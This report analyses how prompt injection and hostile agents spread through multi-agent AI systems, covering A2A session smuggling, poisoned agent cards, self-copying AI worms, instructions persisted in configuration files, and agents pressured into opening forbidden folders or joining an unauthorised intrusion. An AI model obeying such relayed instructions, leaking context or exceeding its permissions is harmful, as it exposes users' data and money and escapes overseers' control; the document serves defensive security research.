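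Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security policies depending on where an instruction comes from, but their experiment cannot quite establish this. In the direct test, the model received the command with a message that demanded immediate execution or told it to ignore what it knew. In the peer test, the second agent could receive the bare command, because the first agent had stripped out the suspicious message. The models may have complied because they trusted the other agent, or because the bare command looked less suspicious. To tell which, the researchers would need to test the same bare command sent by a person.

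The command gets through either way, but the cause affects how to defend against it. Better training might help if the models trust other agents too much. If the first agent is removing the warning signs, the second may need to see the original text.

With the most effective of the six prompts, all 18 models ran the malware in the peer test and still completed the legitimate task, so the user would have had little chance of noticing.

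The researchers also gave agents a much narrower tool, which could only check whether another computer was responding. In tests on three models, they added the malicious command to the address that the tool expected. The direct and document attacks still worked. The peer attack failed with all three models because the second agent took the address from the request and dropped the rest. When the researchers switched to a file-search tool with an option for running other programs, the peer attack worked on all three again. Restating a request can therefore remove an attack as well as disguise it, and the outcome depends heavily on what the second agent's tool can do.

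Neither version of the paper includes a model released after mid-2025, so the 100% figure should not be applied to the models companies were using in late 2026. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports a test by the security vendor Zscaler that included some newer models. Zscaler gave 26 models a web page with hidden instructions to make a small cryptocurrency payment, and four paid. One was Gemini 3 Flash, which is newer than any model in the malware tests. Zscaler used a single agent, though, so it did not test whether a second agent would trust one that had been deceived.

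### Protocol pivoting

In Mohiuddin's "protocol pivoting", the relay crosses from one protocol to another. For example, an agent might receive a planted instruction through A2A and pass it to another agent that can reach an internal service through MCP. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, the receiving agent may accept a command that the system would have rejected coming directly from the attacker.

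Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) dates his findings to the five months before October 2026. The systems were connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. The flaws varied in seriousness, as the details of two of them show.

| System | Severity out of 10 | Problem | Fix |
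|---|---|---|---|
| Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases | 8.0 | The server followed redirects to internal addresses without properly checking where they led | Google added a list of permitted address ranges and blocked unsafe addresses |
| A Rapid7 tool | 2.7 | Press reports link it to MCP but give little technical detail | Rapid7 fixed it in September 2026 |

An attacker might exploit the Google flaw by deceiving an agent, but the flaw was in ordinary server code. Google fixed it by making the server refuse requests for forbidden addresses, whoever makes them. The fix does not stop one agent from passing a planted instruction to another, and the flaw's severity score does not measure how likely that is.

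### Is it just prompt injection?

Vervier objects that all this is a form of prompt injection. Prompt injection is indeed the cause of attacks that begin with planted text. If the first agent never mistook outside text for an instruction, it would have no planted instruction to pass on, and neither Costello's attack nor Lisichkin's would work.

Meged draws a different conclusion from his own attacks on coding agents. He told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the surrounding software made trust decisions. In his example, one stage approves a command because it looks safe, and the next publishes the output because that is the default. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they leak a secret. Novee uses AI agents to test other companies' security, so it benefits when customers look beyond the prompt.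 His argument is still persuasive, because no available defence reliably stops prompt injection. In the ServiceNow attack, data reached the attacker even though injection protection was on.

The second hop gives the attacker more tools. Companies often divide work among narrow agents, partly so that the one reading outside text cannot do much damage. Delegation can remove that protection. Costello's categorising agent looked harmless judged by its own tools alone, but it could call on every discoverable agent in its team.

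Passing a request to another agent does not create new permissions. The record-management agent did only what its configuration and the administrator's access already allowed. A single agent with all the same tools would have been at least as vulnerable, as the Azure DevOps case in the first section showed.

Involving a second agent does not make the first easier to deceive. If *p*₁ is the chance that the first agent accepts the planted instruction and passes it on, and *p*₂ is the chance that the second then carries out the request, the attack succeeds with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂. Suppose the first agent accepts and passes on 2% of planted instructions, and the second carries out 80% of the resulting requests. The attack then works 1.6% of the time, slightly less than the 2% for a single agent that is equally easy to deceive and has all the tools itself.

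That comparison changes if the two agents use different models. A company might use a cheap model to sort tickets and a more resistant one to manage records. The record-management agent might reject the planted text 99.9% of the time if the attacker could send it directly. Going through the sorting agent would then raise the attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 1.6%, because the planted text would never reach the more resistant model.

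Infobae reports that such a relay is especially hard to detect, because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended. AppOmni considers it fairly quick to spot by comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. They can both be right, because the record-management agent's log would show a routine update, while a log of the whole job would show that a request to categorise one ticket ended with an agent copying text from another ticket. A company can notice the mismatch only if it records the two agents' work as a single job.

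## How a hostile agent attacks through a live session

In the ServiceNow and Google cases, the attacker ran none of the agents and had little to do after planting the text. In agent session smuggling, the attacker runs one of the agents and can stay in the conversation, using each answer to decide what to ask for next. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) creates an opportunity for this attack because a remote agent may stop partway through a task and ask for more information.

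### How an A2A session runs

Suppose a financial assistant wants a news summary from a research agent at another company. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains how such an exchange works under the version of the protocol that became final in March 2026:

1. The assistant sends a message containing its request.
2. The research agent opens a task. The task has its own identifier and a context identifier, which ties related tasks together into one conversation.
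3. The research agent works until it finishes or needs something. If it needs information, it marks the task "input required" and sends a question.
4. The assistant answers under the same task identifier, and the work resumes. There may be several rounds of questions and answers.
5. The research agent marks the task as completed and returns the result.

Honest agents need the pause in step 3. A research agent given a vague request may have to ask which companies or months the user cares about. A hostile agent can use the same pause to ask for something else, when the assistant has reason to expect a question. By default, the assistant's call returns only when the task ends or pauses, so the assistant may have nothing to give the user until it answers the agent.

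The assistant also can't easily tell whether a question is necessary, because A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. As Ghumare explains, the assistant gets the agent's card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

A person could judge the question instead, and the documentation seems to be written on that assumption. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "input required" as needing additional input from the user. EMQX's *Send Follow-Up Turns Using Task.context_id and Resume Interrupted Tasks*, a vendor's design for A2A software, has the first agent prompt the user before it resumes the task. But the first agent runs on a language model and often already has the user's data in its context window, so it can answer without asking anyone unless its developer prevents it.

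A conversation can continue after a task is complete. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, an agent that runs on a language model can use the context identifier to manage the model's context. If the assistant reuses that identifier for the user's next request, a hostile agent can resume its attack from where it stopped.

A task can also pause because the remote agent requests authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the request travels back along the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. The A2A specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. A hostile agent might therefore ask for broad permission in the middle of a narrow task, and the company's own software would have to set the limits. AGNTCY has an interest in drawing attention to this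 gap because it promotes an identity system meant to fill it.

### Questions that drew out private data

Unit 42 built its two demonstrations with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and connected the agents through A2A. The victim was a financial assistant based on one of Google's sample agents. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and had four tools for reading the user's portfolio and profile and for buying and selling stock. The hostile agent was a research assistant whose supposed job was to find and summarise company news. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, and its one listed tool was Google Search. The attack therefore didn't require a stronger model than the victim's or any special tools.

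In the first demonstration, the user asked the financial assistant for their portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on AI market news. The assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking clarification questions. The hostile agent was after four things:

- the chat history;
- the system instructions, meaning the developer's standing orders to the assistant;
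- the list of available tools;
- the tool schemas, which specify the inputs that each tool accepts.

The financial assistant gradually disclosed its configuration and its earlier conversation with the user. In its activity log, 17 rows between the original news request (row 10) and the final answer (row 28) record an exchange the user had not asked for. The research assistant's log showed that it had received the financial assistant's capabilities, tool schemas and entire session history. The user had just asked for their portfolio and profile, so the history exposed the customer's finances as well as technical details.

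Unit 42 does not say whether the research assistant used A2A's "input required" state or asked its questions in ordinary replies. The log rows alternate between function calls and function responses, the usual format for an agent using a tool. This suggests that the financial assistant received each question as a tool result and sent each answer as a new call.

If so, the attacker's text travelled in the opposite direction from the relays in the previous section. In the ServiceNow test, the record-management agent received the attacker's request as a task from an agent entitled to assign it one. The financial assistant had assigned the task, and the attacker's requests came back from the agent it had delegated to. A model trained to give tool results less authority than a user's instructions should have been more suspicious of those requests. But a clarification question doesn't look much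 like an attempt to take over, and answering it appears to serve the user's request.

### Ten shares the user never ordered

The second demonstration used the same two agents. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew the financial assistant's tools, either from public information or from the first attack.

As before, the user asked for news and the financial assistant delegated the request to the research assistant. This time the research assistant sent extra "processing requirements" before it answered, which led the financial assistant to use its stock-buying tool to buy ten shares. The research assistant then delivered the news summary, so the request appeared to have gone normally. The log has four rows between the user's request and the legitimate reply, far fewer than in the first attack.

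Unit 42 watched both attacks in ADK's developer interface, which displays every internal action. It expects the user of a finished chatbot to see only the final summary. That is likely for many products, but the team did not test a finished product or observe real users. The ten shares would appear in the user's portfolio, so the user could discover the purchase later even if the conversation didn't reveal it.

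The purchase was possible because the financial assistant could trade without confirmation. A broker could probably have stopped it by making customers approve each order on a separate screen, which Unit 42 recommends. This approval would have been less effective against the first attack, in which the assistant only answered questions from a research service it was supposed to communicate with.

Unit 42 describes only one pair of models and does not report the number of attempts or the success rate. Its demonstrations show that the attack can work on an assistant built this way, but not how often it would work or whether newer models would resist it.

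### What a conversation adds to planted text

The notation from earlier sections helps to show the difference. With a planted document, the attacker chooses the text *A* before the agent reads it and can't change it afterwards. In a live session, the attacker sends a sequence of messages *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and the victim returns answers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. At turn *t*, the victim's model works from all of them:

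LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *q*₁ + *a*₁ + … + *q*ₜ) → *a*ₜ

The hostile agent writes each query *q*ₜ after reading all the earlier answers. If the victim refuses a request, the agent may learn from the refusal how to ask more effectively. It can therefore practise on its actual target, while an attacker who plants a ticket can practise only on a private copy of the software.

A conversation also lets the attacker split a request into several questions. A planted ticket usually has to contain everything the attacker wants, so a filter can check it all at once. A hostile agent can first ask what the assistant is helping with, then ask what kind of data it can look up, then ask for an example. Each question could be reasonable from a research service. To detect the pattern, a defence would have to compare the whole exchange with the user's original request, which is the idea behind the "context grounding"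 that Unit 42 recommends.

The victim assistant's own answers may also help the attacker. Once it has described two of its tools, a request for the rest looks like a continuation of requests it has already answered. This is plausible, but Unit 42 did not compare its series of questions with a single message asking for everything, so its tests don't show that several turns were necessary.

Unit 42 claims that multi-turn attacks are much harder to defend against, relying on a 2024 paper by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, and the attackers in the paper were people. The paper supports the general point that a defence can stop an attack made in one message but fail when the attack is spread over several. It is weaker evidence about a financial assistant, because buying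 shares would break no general safety rule. The assistant has to recognise that its user did not want this particular purchase.

### Repetition and reassurance in A2A tests

Qiao and colleagues, whose agent-card results appeared in the first section, also tested whether repeating a request helps an attacker. They started from Google's A2A samples and built a small hierarchy of agents in ADK, running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A root agent received each prompt and delegated the work. One agent below it answered factual questions, and another held a secret key it was told not to reveal. For the later trials, they added an agent that could read local files but was told not to open sensitive ones.

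The attacker in these tests was a user typing to the root agent, so none of the agents was hostile. The researchers ran each trial five times.

| What the prompt asked for | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The secret key, asked once | 0 of 5 |
| The secret key, with the same prompt repeated up to 15 times | 3 of 5 |
| A system file listing user accounts | 0 of 5 |
| The same file, with an assurance that it was harmless | 1 of 5 |
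| A system password file, with an order to ignore earlier instructions | 0 of 5 |
| A settings file of a kind that often holds credentials | 2 of 5 |
| The same settings file, with an assurance that it was harmless | 5 of 5 |

Qiao and colleagues conclude that repetition can overcome an agent's instructions, but the larger number of attempts could also explain their result. If each request had an independent 6% chance of success, at least one of 15 requests would succeed about 60% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁵), and five single requests would all fail about 73% of the time (0.94⁵). Both figures fit the results without assuming that repetition made the agent more likely to comply. Under either explanation, a session helps a hostile agent by giving it more attempts.

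The assurances are more interesting, because an attacker in a live session can add one after a refusal. The agent opened the settings file in all five runs when the prompt described it as harmless, and in two when it did not. With an assurance about the account file, the attack succeeded at least partly in four of the five runs and fully in one. The samples are very small and the model is old and small, so these results are better treated as examples than as rates.

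The paper also concludes that weaknesses were "amplified" in systems with several agents. Its experiments cannot establish that, because the researchers did not give the same requests to a single agent with the same tools and model. One result suggests the opposite. The researchers put three agents based on the same Llama model in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. In one case, that agent revealed it, but the other two did not repeat it. In three further tests, every agent received a prompt urging it to break a rule, and success rates ranged from 0% to 40% over three to five runs. The paper says that agents often broke the rules after another had done so, but each may have been responding separately to the prompt.

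### Whether an MCP server could do the same

Unit 42 argues that agent session smuggling exploits A2A in ways that are "not possible in MCP", because MCP servers generally handle each tool call in isolation, keep no session history and do not rely on AI models. They therefore cannot develop an attack over several turns.

Unit 42's October 2025 description is fair for many MCP servers, but it was a poor description of the protocol at the time. MCP still had sessions then, and its June 2025 specification already included elicitation, in which a server asks the user for input while handling a call. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses both protocols, also lists sampling as a core feature of the version before the current one. In sampling, a server asks the client's model to generate text for it.

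The current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026 and removed sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, each request is now self-contained, and any copy of a server can answer it. In principle, this brings MCP closer to Unit 42's description. But a server can still store information from earlier requests. It can give the model a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back with its next call, and use it to look up the stored information.

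A server can still ask questions in the middle of a call. It returns a result marked "input_required" with a list of what it needs, and the client sends the original call again with the answers attached. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a server can link the repeated calls by putting its own identifier in a field called `requestState`. For an attacker, this sequence of question, answer and resumed work resembles the pause in an A2A task.

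Elicitation sends the server's question to the user. The Model Context Protocol requires the client to make clear which server is asking and to let the user decline. It also forbids servers from using ordinary forms to request passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. A hostile server could ignore that last rule, so the user's protection depends heavily on how the client displays the request and how carefully the user reads it. Most people would find it odd if a news service asked for a list of their assistant's tools, so elicitation is a poor way to question an assistant in secret. An attacker might still use it to trick the user directly.

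Another limit, described in a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, is that a server may now ask for input only while it is processing a client's request. This prevents unsolicited prompts, but it would not prevent session smuggling, which takes place while a request is open.

Sampling looks more useful to a hostile server because it gives the server access to the client's model. The Model Context Protocol specification shows the user reviewing the server's request before the client forwards it to the model. A client that skipped this review would let the server send text of its choice to the company's model and read the reply. MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, so new software should not adopt it, but it will keep working for at least twelve months. They are also retiring `allServers`, an option that lets a server ask the client to include context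 from every server the client is connected to.

A hostile server may need neither feature. The client's model reads every tool result as text, and a server can return text asking for more details and another call. If the model complies, the server can carry on a conversation with it. Unit 42's own log shows the same pattern of alternating calls and responses. An MCP server can also use a model itself. The Model Context Protocol changelog advises developers who are giving up sampling to connect directly to AI providers, so the protocol's maintainers evidently expect some servers to do this.

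| | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Usual remote party | Another agent, whose inner workings are hidden | A tool or data source, possibly with a model behind it |
| Link between turns | Task and context identifiers | Handles or `requestState`, with no protocol session |
| Request for more information | Task pauses as "input required" | Server returns "input_required" and the client repeats the call |
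| Expected source of the answer | The user, although the client agent may answer by itself | The user for elicitation, or the client's model for sampling |

The protocols therefore differ in degree. Conversation with someone else's agent is normal in A2A, while many MCP servers only look something up and return it. It is too strong to call the attack "not possible" under either the old MCP specification or the current one. This conclusion is based on how MCP works, since Unit 42 did not test the attack with a hostile MCP server.

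### How a hostile agent gets chosen

In Unit 42's demonstrations, the financial assistant was already connected to the research assistant. A real attacker would first have to get an agent connected to the target.

A client normally looks for an agent's card at a standard address on the agent's website, but it can also get cards from a registry or a list its developer has configured. Other agents read the examples of each skill on a card when choosing where to send work, and Ghumare advises developers that these examples are "closer to product copy than to documentation". An attacker could follow the same advice to attract work to a hostile agent.

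An attacker can also hide instructions in the card itself. According to Cohen, the weakness lies in systems that copy a card's text into the delegating agent's instructions. In the notation above, the attacker's text then becomes part of *I*, whereas a message in a live session would normally arrive in *U*. A poisoned card could also take effect before the hostile agent has received any task. If the client loads every available card to compare them, the attack could work even if the client chooses a different agent. Unit 42 adds that an attacker could write a card's skills and examples so that other agents reveal sensitive context or credentials when they use the card.

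Cohen also proposes getting the user to install the hostile agent. His method combines people's trust in language models with the models' hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

An attacker can also make an agent resemble one that the company already wants. The attacker might copy the real agent's skills and use a name that differs by one letter, as people do with misspelt web addresses. Qiao and colleagues tested such a lookalike in the agent-card experiments described in the first section. When they made both descriptions similarly positive, the models still chose the slightly more positive one 84% of the time on average.

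The researchers put the copy in the list of candidates themselves, so these tests skip what may be the hardest part of the attack, getting onto that list. This would be easy with a public registry that accepts anyone's card, but difficult with a short list kept by an administrator. Signed cards can help expose a copy, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signing is optional.

The attacker can also start with an honest agent, or one that behaves honestly for a while. Unit 42 warns that a trusted agent can turn malicious when its operator changes the card or the program behind it. The WhatsApp demonstration in the second section similarly used an MCP tool whose description changed after the user had connected it. An attacker could also break into an honest research company and alter its agent, and every client that had approved the agent would still be connected to it.

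A client can notice a changed card by comparing it with a saved copy. It is much less likely to notice a change in the agent's program, because A2A hides everything behind the card. The name, address, skills and signature could all stay the same while the agent started asking different questions. Unit 42 did not test such a change, since its research assistant was hostile from the start. For a company that approves outside agents by hand, a changed program is probably a more realistic danger than a lookalike agent, because even a careful check at approval reveals little about how the agent will behave after its next update.

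## How planted instructions spread and persist

In the ServiceNow test, the planted instruction stopped at the second agent, which copied the confidential ticket and passed nothing on. To travel further, an instruction has to meet two conditions at every agent it reaches. The agent must obey it, and must also reproduce it in output that another agent reads. In the earlier notation, with *O* for the agent's ordinary output:

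LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) → *O* + *A*

The next agent reads that output, so its own *U* contains *A* again.

Reproducing the instruction is often the harder condition to meet, because models summarise and rephrase what they read, and a detailed instruction loses detail each time. Several of the attacks below therefore use something more reliable than a model for some of the copying, such as a database, a configuration file or a server that the attacker runs.

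### Early demonstrations

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one out of text and called it Morris II. It targets email assistants that store incoming messages and look them up when drafting new ones:

1. The attacker sends an email telling the model to repeat the email's text in its answer and to add private data.
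2. The recipient's assistant stores the email in its database.
3. The assistant later retrieves the email while drafting a reply to someone else. The model obeys, so the draft contains both the text and the data.
4. The next recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process starts again.

In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Nassi describes a second version in which an instruction hidden in an image makes the assistant forward the message to other people.

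The researchers revised their paper in January 2025. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, they used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. In a test over 20 hops, the text copied itself and carried out its task nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers used their own email software. Also, the private data went to other people in the chain, so an attacker would have had to be one of them to receive it.

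In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) carried out the attack within a single system. They built chains of agents in which the first read a document, email or web page and each later agent worked on the output of those before it. The planted text included different instructions for agents with different tools. For example, one agent fetched records from a database and another wrote code to send them out. The text also included an instruction for every agent to pass on the whole text.

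To see whether the copying mattered, Lee and Tiwari compared the copying attack with a simpler one in which the first agent just told the second what to do. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the simpler attack often failed to spread beyond two agents. When all agents shared the full message history, copying mattered less. In longer chains it even hindered data theft, and the simpler attack did about 8% better on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying gave each agent another task it could fail at.

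When agents share a history, they can all see the planted text even if none of them repeats it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated team of household robots, where one model call contained every robot's observations. Text planted in one robot's input could affect its teammates. Giving each robot a separate call reduced the problem but did not remove it. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, with only five runs per attack condition.

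A model also needs some competence to copy a planted instruction. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, GPT-3.5 resisted more attacks than the stronger GPT-4o, but often because it made mistakes. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the instruction in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the text or did nothing. A more capable model may therefore be harder to infect but better at spreading the instruction once infected.

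### When an outbreak grows

Suppose an infected agent's output reaches *k* clean agents, and each obeys and repeats the planted instruction with probability *p*. The first agent then infects *kp* others on average, those agents together infect (*kp*)² more, and so on. The outbreak can grow when *kp* is greater than 1 and should die out when it is less.

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 4, for example, *kp* is 0.8, and the outbreak reaches an average of five agents, including the first. With *k* = 10, *kp* is 2 and the number of new infections doubles each round. Even then, the outbreak has about a 16% chance of dying out early, because the first few infected agents may happen to infect nobody.

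Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, added recovery to this picture. They simulated agents that chat in random pairs, with one asking a question and the other answering. The infection was an image, specially altered to make a model behave harmfully. An infected questioner sent the image to its partner, which stored it in an album and might use it in a later chat. If *c* is the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round, then:

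d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term is new infections, halved because only half the agents ask questions in any round, and the second is recoveries. The infection spreads only if β is greater than 2γ, and it levels off when the share of infected agents reaches 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, three-quarters of the agents would end up carrying the image.

In the largest simulation, one altered image infected almost all of one million agents within 27 to 31 rounds. But every agent ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, and the researchers had designed the image to work on it. In a company whose agents run on several models, the chance of an infected agent infecting another (β) would probably be lower.

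In tests reported in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a poisoned document made an agent exceed its role in 48% of attempts, and a poisoned message from another agent did so in 36%. A rough calculation for text puts the chance of both steps working at 0.48 × 0.36, or about 17%. Adding a third agent would lower it to about 6%.

This assumes that the steps are independent, but wording that works on one agent may be more likely than average to work on the next. Both rates are also the highest from three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), so 17% is probably too high for newer ones. Neither rate measures whether an agent repeated the instruction. If 36% of agents both obeyed and repeated it, an infected agent would need to reach only three others for *kp* to exceed 1. An instruction can therefore spread through a network with enough branches even if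 it is likely to fail along any single path.

A company-wide average rate of spread can hide the risk of an outbreak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with invented numbers and two groups, networked agents and more isolated ones. Each infected networked agent infects an average of 0.75 networked and 0.40 isolated agents. Each infected isolated agent infects an average of 0.55 networked and 0.45 isolated agents. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone. But each infected networked agent also leads to another 0.40 networked infections through the isolated group, for a total of 1.15, so the outbreak grows. Isolating a group of agents therefore helps less if they still exchange files with the others.

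### Where the instruction stays

In Gu and colleagues' simulation, agents recovered because each album held a fixed number of images and dropped the oldest. Company agents may retain planted instructions much longer, since many keep records and settings after a conversation ends.

| Where the text stays | When an agent reads it again | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | During the same session | Clearing the context |
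| Shared database, memory or stored records | When a search or later task brings it up | Rebuilding the store from records of known origin |
| Start-up configuration file | Every time the agent starts | Restoring a protected copy |
| Add-on or software package | When the agent uses it | Uninstalling it and rebuilding the system |

Text stored in a database affects an agent only if it is retrieved into the context window. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, recency and relevance. A model rated the importance, and the planted text included a line telling that model to give it full marks. With the line, the infection reached every agent in about five turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. Without it, the text scored 1.94 out of 10 for importance and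 the infection died out after three turns.

Stored records can be dangerous even if nobody copies them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an attack called Memmorph, which planted records disguised as technical facts, incident reports or company policies. Three records were enough for success rates of up to 85.9%. Replacing the model would not help, because the new one would read the same records. If several agents share a store, one of them can save a record that the others later treat as company knowledge.

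Configuration files are more dependable for an attacker because an agent loads them without searching. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that makes an agent write the planted text into two places in its own instruction file. One entry runs at the start of every session, and the other is a standing rule to attach the text to ordinary replies, where other agents will read it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* tested this on OpenClaw, an agent framework with file tools and messaging, using five models and 2,250 trials. The full attack succeeded in 63% of trials. Once the text was in the start-up file, it survived five restarts in all 90 persistence tests. When agents passed on a link or a malicious add-on, the infection spread more than four hops on average, in tests that stopped at five. When they had to repeat the instruction in words, the wording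 degraded and the average was three hops.

Blocking the harmful command didn't always stop the spread. Some agents could no longer run it but still kept the planted instructions and passed them on, which could infect an agent with broader permissions. The full chain never succeeded when the agents ran in temporary sandboxes that could not change the real configuration file.

Other attacks use files to cross between products. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports attacks that spread between agent frameworks through files that agents reload, and argues that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems. An agent can come under an attacker's control just by opening a file, though security teams usually worry more about who can change it. AgentHopper, a demonstration described in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), used code repositories both to store its instructions and to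 carry them between coding assistants.

### Tests on newer models

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open persuasion could get agents to adopt an idea and spread it. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one a system prompt containing an ideology and a drive to spread it. That agent could only send direct messages. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. The researchers used another model to rewrite the prompt over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

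An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was low when the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to spread the ideology to the rest. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. The paper concludes that the risk is "real but currently limited". Two of its authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

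A model that resists a harmful ideology may still be vulnerable to agent smuggling, because a request to copy a field between two tickets looks harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected AI supremacy but adopted a harmless devotion to whales, and its agents began a whale acoustics project in the middle of their coding work.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) describes how a planted instruction can spread between assistants that have private memories and can't send each other messages. One person's assistant reads a poisoned report and stores the instruction in its memory. Days later, the person asks it to write a different document, and it includes the instruction. A colleague's assistant then reads that document and stores the instruction too. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hops.

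Those results depended on the attacker's server, which put a fresh copy of the full text into each new document. An assistant had to retain only the attacker's goal and an instruction to send new documents through the server. Without the server, the attack lost detail at every hop. The researchers correctly point out that the assistant still has to write the essential instructions into its draft before calling the server, but the server repairs copying errors that would otherwise weaken the attack. They also argue that outside access is common, since OpenClaw lets agents fetch public web addresses by default. A company that blocks unknown addresses would face only the weaker version of the attack.

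### One compromised agent in a team

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm one malicious agent can do to a team. Their benchmark contains 300 attacks on teams of four agents, each with a different job, working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They tested ten models in AutoGen and CrewAI, the two frameworks that Unit 42 used for its investment assistant. In 50 of the attacks, they added malicious instructions to one agent's system prompt and left the other three unchanged. The table shows how often these attacks fully succeeded in AutoGen.

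| How the team worked | Average over ten models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| A central orchestrator assigned the work | 44% | 20% and 60% |
| Agents took turns in a fixed order | 47% | 26% and 66% |
| Agents chose who went next | 47% | 28% and 70% |

The system almost never refused. When an attack failed, it was usually because the system tried to carry out the malicious task but did not finish. Three honest agents were therefore a poor safeguard, and having an orchestrator made little difference.

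These rates are weaker evidence of spread, because an attack could succeed through the compromised agent's own actions, without persuading any other agent. When the attack required malicious agents to work together, full success ranged from 0% to 34%, partly because one agent sometimes completed its part while another did not. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also old by late 2026.

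### Influence without an instruction

Agents can also lead one another astray without an outside attacker. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports August findings from the evaluation organisation METR that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

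The security vendor Check Point tested this kind of influence in an experiment it published in October 2026. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a finance-team agent that needed a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. The correct response was to report the problem and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board of messages that the researchers had scripted for ten teammates.

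Direct persuasion made the agent less likely to open the folder. The rate fell from 33% of runs without persuasion to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour.

Watching teammates change their minds had the opposite effect. The teammates first agreed to obey the rule and later reported that they had opened the folder, without asking the agent to do the same. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate did this, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

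Laurmaa suggests that reversals look like new information and arguments like pressure. In the few explanations it gave, the agent cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted, which gives this some support. The reversals may have made that message more believable. The experiment used one unnamed model and one scenario, which the researchers had adjusted so that the agent began close to undecided. A firmer rule might have produced a much smaller effect. Check Point also sells software that blocks such actions.

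If the effect holds more widely, the *kp* calculation could underestimate some outbreaks. It treats *p* as fixed, but here each teammate that broke the rule made the agent more likely to break it too. In a follow-up test, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones, so one violation could help cause the next. Those later messages would contain no planted text. The agent's own account would not reveal the influence either, since it never named a teammate as a reason in more than 400 violations.

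## What an attacker can reach inside an organisation

A map of which agents may call which others gives a better idea of what an attacker can reach than any one agent's list of tools. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another wherever the first may hand the second a task. An agent's effective reach is every tool held by that agent or by any agent it can call, directly or through others:

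Reach(*a*) = tools of *a* + tools of every agent that the arrows lead to from *a*

This is an upper limit, because an arrow means only that the system permits a call. The second agent may refuse the request, or a person may have to approve the action. The limit is still useful, because planted text can only make an agent use tools that belong to that agent or to agents it can call.

The map also needs arrows for shared files and memory, because data can pass through them without one agent calling another. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) considers a case in which one agent reads sensitive data and writes it to a file, and a second agent later reads the file and sends the contents out.

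### Three agents that look safe

Suppose a help desk divides its work among three agents. The reader agent reads tickets from outside and can call the other two. The records agent looks up confidential customer records, and the mail agent sends email. Neither can call another agent.

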